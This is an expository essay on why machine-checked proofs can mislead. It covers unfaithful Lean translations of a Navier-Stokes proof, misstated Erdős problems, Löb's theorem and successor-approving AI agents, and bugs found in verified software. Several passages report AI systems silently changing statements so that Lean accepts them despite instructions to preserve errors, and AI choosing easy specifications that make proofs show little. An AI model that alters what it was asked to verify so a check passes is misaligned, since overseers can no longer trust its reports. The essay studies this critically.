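Lean's default values can hide a definition that makes no sense. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to defining n as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, because every n equals n + 0. But Lean's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so n = 0 and r = 1/(n + 1) = 1. Lean then accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although a careful reader would have rejected the definition of n.

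Specialists sometimes find faulty formal statements of famous problems. In a January discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan said he thought an existing Lean version of the Navier-Stokes problem was wrong. He remembered the collection it came from as mostly AI-generated, and someone else claimed to be using it already.

### Correct answers to misstated problems

The two answers that exploited gaps in the wording of the 100-conjecture study each depended on a single missing condition. One conjecture said that certain convex functions f of two variables must be quadratic if they satisfy a particular equation. Every term of that equation contains a second derivative of the quantity

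$$w = (\det D^2 f)^a$$

where D²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f and a is a fixed number. The team's wording allowed a = 0. In that case w is 1 everywhere, its derivatives are all zero, and every f satisfies the equation. The model's counterexample was f = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, which meets the other conditions and isn't quadratic.

The other conjecture was about varifolds, which are generalized surfaces whose parts can carry weights. The original problem required whole-number weights, but the team's version didn't. The model took a flat plane and added parallel planes at heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with weights $e^{-4}$, $e^{-16}$, $e^{-64}$ and so on. The weights shrink so quickly that the stack is extremely close to the single plane near a point on it without ever coinciding with it, which the conjecture ruled out.

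Both omissions made the claim stronger than its authors intended, so the counterexamples refute the team's versions and leave the originals open.

An omission can also make a problem too easy to prove. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* describes the case of Erdős problem 124, which is about writing large numbers as sums of powers and had been open for more than 30 years. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved it in about six hours, and a proof checker had accepted the proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the problem has two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

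Terence Tao explained that Erdős discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion, but mathematicians overlooked this connection for years. Neither a proof checker nor a perfect translator could have prevented the mistake, because it was in Erdős's own text. A surprisingly simple solution to an old problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement. Tao said people were already searching the other Erdős problems for similar misstatements.

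### The two versions of the Navier-Stokes proof

OpenAI says its Navier-Stokes result establishes statements C and D in the official description of the prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. His reaction is some evidence that OpenAI answered the intended question, though he may not have examined the Lean statement.

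The formal proof came after the written one. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalize and verify the result. Bastounis and colleagues examined whether the Lean proof follows the 166-page paper.

They begin with a much simpler case, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this factorization gives −1, but p(0) is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean accepted the new proof, but the written proof is still wrong.

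In OpenAI's paper, one of the mismatches concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a periodic function of two variables. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using m + 4 derivatives of F:

$$\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m} \le C_m\,\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5 derivatives, although m + 4 are enough. F can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, the size of each wave falls like $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Reversing N raises the exponent by one, and taking m derivatives raises it by m, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The sum of $|k|^{-3}$ over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof sums $|k|^{-4}$ instead, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

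By this calculation, the paper's estimate looks right, and the Lean version is weaker because it requires one more derivative. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so the Lean proof still works with the extra requirement, but Lean did not check the estimate as printed.

The other mismatch is larger. To bound the fluid's pressure, the paper uses a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof combines easier results instead. The Lean proof's bound has an extra term that depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. GPT-6 Astra also identified both mismatches when Bastounis and colleagues asked about these passages. Their prompts said they were concerned about the translation, which could have influenced the model, but the code is public, so others can check the comparison.

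Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Their findings are compatible with OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two different proofs, but if they did, the paper still needs referees. According to the Hindustan Times, Kevin Buzzard told mathematicians at the Royal Society that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

A Lean proof of a theorem may barely change how much anyone should trust the written proof. Suppose a mathematician gives a written proof a 50% chance of working. If it works, an AI system has a 90% chance of producing a Lean proof of the theorem. If it doesn't, the system still has a 60% chance of producing one by another route. Once Lean accepts a proof, the chance that the written one works rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

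A successful formalization would be much stronger evidence that the written proof is correct if the system had to follow that proof step by step. If it could then formalize only 5% of flawed proofs, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, that the written proof is correct. A system that revises its code until Lean accepts something doesn't have to follow the written proof, and if that proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

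### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They describe the task as harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case.

The proof uses definitions of the form "let n be the least number with a certain property", which make sense only if some number has the property. Here, n has the property if a polynomial equation containing n and at least nine unknowns has no solution in natural numbers. Someone who could solve the halting problem could test any particular n by writing a program that tries every possible solution and stops when it finds one, then determining whether the program ever stops. But to find out whether any n has the property, they might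 have to test infinitely many values.

Equations like these can encode the behavior of any program, so deciding whether a suitable n exists is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program runs forever on at least one input. Even a solver of the halting problem couldn't always decide that. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" makes the question harder, without limit. A system that must either translate each text faithfully or correctly declare it untranslatable would have to answer all these questions, so it cannot exist.

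We can infer very little from the theorem about how often translations of ordinary papers are wrong. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though no method works for every program. Similarly, a mathematician usually proves that an object exists before using it, and a translator can require that proof.

A translator that can decline to answer also avoids the problem. If it can't show that n exists, it can report that, or list the existence of n as an assumption for a person to check. Bastounis and colleagues accept that an AI translator has to leave some cases undecided, and say they will publish work on designing trustworthy translators.

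Their theorem doesn't explain the two Navier-Stokes mismatches either, because neither involves a definition whose meaning depends on an unsolvable problem. A simpler explanation is that a proof counted as a success if Lean accepted it, and Lean doesn't compare proofs with papers.

### Translating back into English

A mathematician who can't read Lean could ask a model to translate the formal statement back into English. Khaitan and colleagues used this method, called back-translation, for the 13 problems they formalized. One model translated each Lean statement into literal mathematical English and was told to preserve any change in meaning, not repair it. An independent judge then compared the English with the source and listed discrepancies, such as a wrong quantifier, a missing hypothesis, a changed conclusion or a theorem that might be empty.

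The judge found two faults in an earlier draft. One statement left out a change of scale between two sets of coordinates, which would have made one of its hypotheses vacuous. The varifold theorem no longer stated that some weights weren't whole numbers. The team corrected both faults, and the judge then passed all 13 statements.

Those 13 include the two answers to misstated questions. In the varifold case, the original problem excludes fractional weights. The judge had noticed that the Lean theorem didn't mention them, but it still passed the corrected version. Presumably it was comparing the Lean file with the team's incomplete wording, and comparing two texts can't reveal a condition that is missing from both.

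Back-translation can also fail because the models share a mistake. If a Lean file defines `Stationary` incorrectly, a model may translate the name as "stationary" without working through the definition. The back-translation then appears to the judge to match the original statement. Khaitan and colleagues attached comments to their named hypotheses, citing the informal statements behind them. These comments help human readers, but a model given them could repeat the intended meaning instead of what the Lean code states. Removing comments and replacing suggestive names with neutral ones would make the check more independent.

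The 13 passes don't give the judge's false acceptance rate, which the team could estimate by planting errors in correct Lean statements.

Translating a whole Lean proof back into English leaves more work. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would have to check that the new English version accurately describes the Lean proof, and then that its reasoning matches the original paper's.

### How often translations are wrong

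In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully a system translated students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. LeanSide turns each step into a Lean statement, tries to prove it, and shows the student its interpretation in English. It writes the statement first, with `sorry` in place of the proof, to keep the proof search from changing the step's meaning.

In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs. People who knew the course material judged each step and its translation:

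| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 1.7% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 18.8% |

Overall, 3.5% of the translations were unfaithful, but incorrect steps were about 11 times as likely as correct ones to be translated unfaithfully. In 12 cases the system had corrected a student's small mistake, such as a missing transpose that made two matrices impossible to multiply. Lean wouldn't accept the statement as written, so the model changed it until Lean did, despite instructions to preserve errors. ChatGPT made the same kind of silent repair to the false proof about the cubic.

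Even at the lower rate, a correct proof with 40 steps would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one unfaithful translation, if the errors were independent. The rate for a research paper could be lower or higher, since its author writes more precisely than a student but its steps are harder. Guo and colleagues used fast, relatively weak models to keep the system responsive, but they expect stronger models to reduce unfaithfulness only slightly.

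Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations, so they missed about one in six. They tended to look first at steps with error messages and sometimes overlooked an altered step that the system had marked as verified. But in 11 rounds of revision, students found their own mistakes because the English version differed from what they had written. They knew what they had meant, an advantage that a reader of someone else's proof doesn't have.

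Larger projects can have much higher error rates. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at one book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and who couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another user found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly the ones already in Mathlib. These informal inspections don't give an error rate for the whole library, but they found faults that Meta's faithfulness checks, done mainly by other AI systems, had missed.

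A textbook contains thousands of statements that each need checking. For a single theorem, the mathematician can ask a specialist to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. These may fill only a few pages even when the proof runs to millions of lines. She would then know whether Lean has proved her conjecture, but checking the forty-page argument would still require a referee or a step-by-step comparison with the Lean proof.

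## Whether a reasoner can prove itself reliable

A specialist who confirms that a Lean theorem states the right conjecture still relies on Lean to check the proof correctly. Lean can express statements about programs and logic, so the specialist might ask for a Lean proof that everything Lean proves is true. Two twentieth-century theorems in logic show that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself.

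### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Both theorems are about a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A formal proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode, so a theory about numbers can also express statements about its own proofs. Logicians write $\Box P$ for "T proves P".

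Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that a consistent theory T can't prove its own consistency if a program can list T's axioms and T contains enough arithmetic to reason about proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA) contains more than enough. Logicians can write the statement that T is consistent as $\neg\Box(0=1)$.

Anyone who found a proof in T that T is consistent should conclude that T is inconsistent, because a consistent theory that meets the other conditions never proves its own consistency. An inconsistent theory does, since it proves every statement.

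Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If T proves $\Box P \to P$, meaning "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. His derivation needs three facts about T:

- If T proves A, then T proves $\Box A$. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify it by calculation.
- T proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$. Joining a proof of "A implies B" to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
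- T proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$. This is the first fact, proved inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, "if T proves L, then P", which Gödel's method for building such sentences supplies. T proves each line below.

| Line | Statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box P \to P$ | The assumption: if T proves P, then P |
| 2 | $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to P)$ | L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P" |
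| 3 | $\Box(L \to (\Box L \to P))$ | T proves one direction of line 2, so it also proves that it does |
| 4 | $\Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to P)$ | If T proves L, it also proves what L says |
| 5 | $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box P)$ | If T proves L, and proves that it proves L, then it proves P |
| 6 | $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$ | If T proves L, it proves that it proves L |
| 7 | $\Box L \to \Box P$ | From lines 5 and 6: if T proves L, it proves P |
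| 8 | $\Box L \to P$ | From lines 7 and 1: if T proves L, then P |
| 9 | $L$ | Line 8 is exactly what L says, so T has proved L |
| 10 | $\Box L$ | T can verify its proof of L |
| 11 | $P$ | From lines 8 and 10 |

The derivation uses the assumption in line 1 only once, to get from "T proves P" to P in line 8. Without that assumption, the derivation stops at line 7.

Gödel's theorem follows if P is the statement 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, $\Box P \to P$ is then equivalent to "T is consistent". If T proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem, and so be inconsistent.

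The same argument rules out a general proof of "whatever I prove is true". A theory that proved $\Box P \to P$ for every statement P would prove every statement, including false ones. A consistent theory can prove $\Box P \to P$ only for statements it already proves, so the extra assurance is useless.

### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, ask what this means for an AI system that designs its own replacement. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, which can then do the same.

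Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and makes a change only if it can prove in a formal theory T that the change is safe. It plans to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same rule and theory. The original agent can prove that its successor will make a change only after finding a proof in T that the change is safe. It must still show that if T proves a change is safe, the change is safe.

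That step is an instance of $\Box P \to P$. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it only if it can already prove that the particular change is safe. So the agent would have to check all of its successor's future changes in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the agent can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

One way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. In one sequence of such theories, $T_0$ is PA, and each $T_{n+1}$ is $T_n$ with added axioms that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the sequence ends after a hundred handovers.

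Another method, which Benja Fallenstein proposed under the name parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the agent acts only if it can prove that its goal will hold for the next κ steps. In place of full self-trust, the theory has this rule for each statement φ about κ:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\to\; \bigl(\Box\,\varphi(\kappa) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1)\bigr)$$

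If the successor proves that a change is safe for κ steps, the original agent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent checks the first step itself, which brings the total back to κ. This rule doesn't lead to a contradiction, because it is trivially true when κ is 0, and if it is true for one value of κ, it is true for the next.

The drawback is that the agent's trust is always limited by a countdown. Someone outside the system can see that the argument works for any κ, however large, but the agent can't prove this, because doing so would prove its own theory sound. The goal also has to fit a limited horizon, which allows goals like "cause no damage in the next κ steps" but not "press this button eventually".

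Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) shows why removing the countdown would be dangerous. An agent has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. If it fully trusts its successors to get the button pressed, it can leave the job to tomorrow's agent. Tomorrow's agent can reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their work to agents that weigh probabilities, but they call the extension very crude and leave the general problem open. The obstacle they describe applies only to an agent that demands a proof before it acts. A developer who approves a new model because it did well on tests avoids the obstacle but has no proof that the model is safe.

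### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem rules out proving T's consistency in a different theory. Set theory easily proves that PA is consistent, because it can construct the whole numbers and show that they satisfy PA's axioms. Gerhard Gentzen proved the same thing in 1936 by adding a strong form of induction to a weak theory of arithmetic. Someone who doubts PA may doubt these assumptions too, and set theory can't prove its own consistency any more than PA can. The result resembles Hume's regress of checks on checks, but in both cases each new doubt can be small.

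PA can also prove a great deal about its own reliability case by case. It proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so for any proof in PA, PA can prove that the axioms used don't lead to a contradiction. But it can't prove the single statement that all finite sets of its axioms are consistent.

A person can also reasonably be very confident that T is consistent, because the theorems limit only what T can prove. Mathematicians have used PA for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and they have a clear picture of the numbers it describes. These are good reasons to be very confident that PA is consistent, although neither is a proof in PA.

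A theory can even prove its own consistency if it is weak enough to fall outside Gödel's conditions. Dan Willard studied such theories in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001). These theories take subtraction and division as basic operations instead of addition and multiplication, and can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This is a severe restriction, since ordinary mathematics relies on multiplication throughout. It also means the theories can't prove the existence of some of the very large numbers used to encode proofs in Gödel's argument.

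Willard's theories contain their own consistency as an axiom, so proving it takes one line. Adding such a self-referential axiom to Peano arithmetic would make it inconsistent. Willard used ordinary mathematics to show that his theories stay consistent, and that outside argument is the reason to trust them.

### Proof checkers with correctness proofs

A proof checker is a program, so someone can try to prove that it never accepts an invalid proof. Such a proof can rule out implementation faults like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It can't remove every assumption about the logic, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's whole logic is consistent, its consistency can't be proved in Lean.

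Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when a certain extension of the usual set theory is consistent. The extension adds axioms that provide arbitrarily many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. Lean and this extended set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who already accepts the extended set theory therefore takes no extra logical risk by accepting Lean.

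Three of the checkers that accepted the Riemann Hypothesis proof have complete or partial correctness proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, tests each of them on 97 invalid proofs it should reject and 150 valid ones it should accept. A checker can decline a test it doesn't support.

| Checker | Written in | What the proof covers | Invalid proofs | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
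| lean4lean | Lean | Parts of the kernel | 97 rejected | 143 accepted, 7 wrongly rejected |
| con-leche | Lean | No false theorem accepted, if set theory is consistent | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined |
| con-ron | Rust | The same guarantee | 94 rejected, 3 declined | 144 accepted, 6 declined |

Carneiro's lean4lean has the weakest guarantee of the three. It includes a formal description of Lean's logic and proofs that parts of the checker follow it. As of 2025, nobody had formalized the proof that this logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from true axioms to a false conclusion. The work did expose a soundness bug, but lean4lean is still a poor independent check on the official kernel, as the Collatz case showed.

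The guarantees for con-leche and con-ron rule out accepting false theorems. They don't cover rejecting valid proofs, so the declined tests don't contradict them. Despite their caution, both checkers are faster than the official kernel, which needs 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib. Con-leche needs 17 minutes and con-ron less than 10.

Mint (2026) describes these proofs as addressing concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic. They do this by making the checkers' reliability depend on set theory, which is an improvement only for someone who trusts set theory more than Lean's logic. Even with a proof about a program's source code, we still have to trust the compiler and the hardware. For con-ron, we also have to trust that the formal account of what Rust code does is accurate.

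Even if set theory is consistent, it could still prove false statements. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but the new axiom is false. For the Riemann Hypothesis, however, consistency is enough to ensure that the hypothesis is true if set theory proves it. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when a certain inequality holds for every positive whole number. If the hypothesis were false, some number would violate the inequality, and a finite calculation would prove it. Set theory would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

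One of the arena's valid tests is an export of con-leche itself, presumably including its correctness proof. The checker accepts it, but this alone is weak evidence because a faulty checker might also accept a bad proof of its own correctness. The official kernel and nanoda also accept it, which is stronger evidence because they run different code.

### Logical induction

People often have to estimate whether a mathematical statement is true before anyone has proved or refuted it. Ordinary probability theory gives little help, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what one already believes. If a mathematician's axioms settle a conjecture, she would have to be certain from the start whether it is true.

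*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these estimates as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each day the market sets prices for more statements, while a separate program slowly proves theorems in a theory such as PA. Traders, which are strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out, buy and sell at the market's prices.

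Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before the statements are settled by considering every assignment of true and false compatible with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

Calibration follows from this condition. Suppose the market keeps charging 90 cents for a certain kind of conjecture, but only half of these conjectures are true. A trader can sell one share in each for 90 cents and pay out 50 cents on average. If it waits for old bets to settle before making many new ones, it can limit its losses while its profits grow forever. The condition rules this out, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually change.

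The formal result applies to a list of statements that a fast program can generate and that the theory eventually proves or refutes. Suppose the market prices infinitely many of them between 60 and 70 cents. If the share of these that are true approaches a limit, that limit is between 60% and 70%. "True" here means that the theory proves them, so a logical inductor built on a false theory would learn to predict false theorems.

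Prices can also reflect patterns among provable statements before the proofs are found. If a fast program can generate a series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one close to $1 by the time it appears in the list, even if its proof will take far longer to find.

A logical inductor also comes to trust itself, in a limited sense. If $P_n(\varphi)$ is its price for φ on day n, then for a later day m its prices roughly satisfy:

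$$P_n\bigl(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

If the reasoner assumes that it will later consider φ at least 80% likely, it considers φ at least about 80% likely now. This is a probabilistic analogue of "whatever I prove is true", and it avoids Löb's theorem because it is approximate and never treats a probability as a proof.

The market handles self-reference similarly. One example is the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Over time, the price for each day's version approaches 50 cents, and whether the sentence is true depends on differences too small for traders to exploit.

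A logical inductor based on PA also becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, even if that length grows very quickly from day to day. But the probability it assigns to the full statement "PA is consistent" approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1. That value doesn't have to be close to 1, so the inductor can be much more confident in each bounded version than in the general claim.

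Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm combines more and more possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. The search is far too slow for practical use.

Even with a faster algorithm, the guarantees would apply only in the long run. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could gain only a limited amount in that time. No finite record of forecasts can therefore show whether a system meets the definition. By contrast, a conformal threshold can limit the error rate after a few hundred test proofs, as long as new proofs resemble them. The mathematician needs a probability for her forty-page proof now, when a logical inductor could still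 give it any price.

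## Proofs about software and physical systems

A sound proof of the right statement is enough to establish a mathematical conjecture, but a company that wants to rely on a program needs more, because the program will run on a physical machine, read files from strangers and depend on other software. To verify a program, someone writes a mathematical model of what it does and a specification of what it should do, then proves that the model meets the specification under assumptions about the program's surroundings. If the specification leaves something out or an assumption is false, the program can fail even though the proof is sound.

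### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. This Lean routine meets the specification:

```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
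```

If a developer specifies only that a sorting routine's output must be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list is always in order. The developer also has to require each number to appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. If the developer required only that the output have the same length as the input, the routine could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If every output number also had to appear in the input, the routine could still return 1, 1, 1.

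The improved specification still doesn't limit how long the routine takes. Uncontrolled running time might only annoy someone sorting a list, but it can be a security fault in encryption software. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes code that passes every test but takes slightly different amounts of time depending on the secret key. An attacker could use those differences to work out the key. A proof would catch this only if the specification covered timing.

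A single test would have exposed `emptySort`. Although a test covers only one input, a person looking at the result can notice problems outside the property that the proof establishes for every input. As another safeguard, De Moura, Lean's chief architect, suggests using a slow and obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast one always gives the same output.

An AI system that writes its own specification can choose one that is easy to meet, which weakens De Moura's claim that a proof, unlike a set of tests, "cannot be gamed". *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that study existing software, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it with almost no human involvement. They produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three pieces of software and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are good evidence that the method is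 useful, much better than the number of theorems, because a machine-checked theorem can show very little, as the one about `emptySort` does.

### The compression library lean-zip

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude had little human guidance and no special training in theorem proving. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

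$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d$$

The original theorem covers any data $d$ smaller than one gigabyte. De Moura says this limit came from how Claude built the proof. By June, users could choose the theorem's maximum data size, according to slides from Lean (2026).

This equation alone doesn't show that lean-zip saves any space, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, so it doesn't limit what happens when lean-zip opens a damaged or malicious file from a stranger.

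In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude test lean-zip by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. To keep Claude from giving up early, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation that would have revealed the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software more than 105 million times and found two faults.

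One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and the archive reader used this number without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service that opens ZIP files.

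The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory, but it computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to zero at $2^{64}$. If a file's stated size is $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more than that into them, which can overwrite other data in memory. When kirancodes wrote the post, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

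The fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code. Lean's design probably explains much of this result, because it prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs. The archive reader, which was unverified, also had no memory faults of its own.

### Where the bugs are in verified software

Earlier studies of verified software found a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested 11 compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, then translated each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had mistranslated the program.

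This method misses a bug if all the compilers make the same mistake. Programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did share mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs occur in stages that work on an internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and, over three years, reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. CompCert, a largely verified compiler, had six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in an unverified part that processed the source text first. One made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The next program in the chain rejected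 the faulty instructions. They then tested a newer version of CompCert, with more of its code verified, for about six years of processor time and found no further cases of wrong code.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that its protocol, the rules the servers follow, keeps the copies consistent. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

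| Software | Faults found in the part that was proved | Faults found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | None | 1 in the archive reader, 1 in Lean's runtime |
| CompCert | No wrong-code bugs | 6 in the unverified front end, 2 from the description of the processor |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | None in the protocols | 11 in code connecting the verified part to its surroundings, 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools |

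Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Chapar's proof assumed that messages between servers arrive exactly once, but its connecting code used network messages that can get lost or arrive twice. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi's code deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between would lose both.

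Unusually, one of these bugs caused a crash inside code generated from a verified function. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The function's logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it needed.

The specification bug in IronFleet resembles the mistake in the sorting example. Users generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the code explaining it.

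Developers can use the same method to look for gaps in a specification, by deliberately breaking a program and checking whether it still passes. They should also test the verification tool on a program that has to fail. In IronFleet, a script stopped reading the tool's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed. The script could therefore report success for any program, including one that asserted something plainly false.

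For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because those systems are larger and have far more users. Still, all four had protocol bugs, while no one found any in the three verified systems. This is good evidence that proofs prevent the errors they cover, and a reason for developers to focus their testing on specifications and the code around the verified part.

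### Fetzer's argument

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) had argued decades earlier that no proof or other method can guarantee, even in theory, what a running program will do. He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program that makes a physical computer behave in a certain way. People can prove things about the algorithm by reasoning alone, but they can only learn from experience how a physical object behaves, and experience never gives the certainty of a proof.

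Many computer scientists were furious. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer was attacking a goal that nobody in the field had. Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with Knight on separately written programs, was one of the ten signatories. Fetzer answered that people shouldn't pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance, but that he had never called it useless.

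He had some reason to think that people believed this. The computer scientist Tony Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be found from its text by deductive reasoning. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage in 1989 but accidentally left out the words about the environment. When a reader pointed out the omission, Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer's objection applies only if Hoare meant the physical surroundings.

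Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* is the most useful reply to Fetzer. Every application of mathematics to the world depends on a model, and only evidence can show that the model fits. Computers are easier to model than most things because people designed them to follow simple rules. Barwise was much less optimistic about modeling a computer's users and surroundings. An American early-warning system once reported a massive Soviet attack after its radar signals bounced off the rising moon, a possibility its designers hadn't anticipated. A proof that the program handled its inputs correctly wouldn't have prevented the false alarm.

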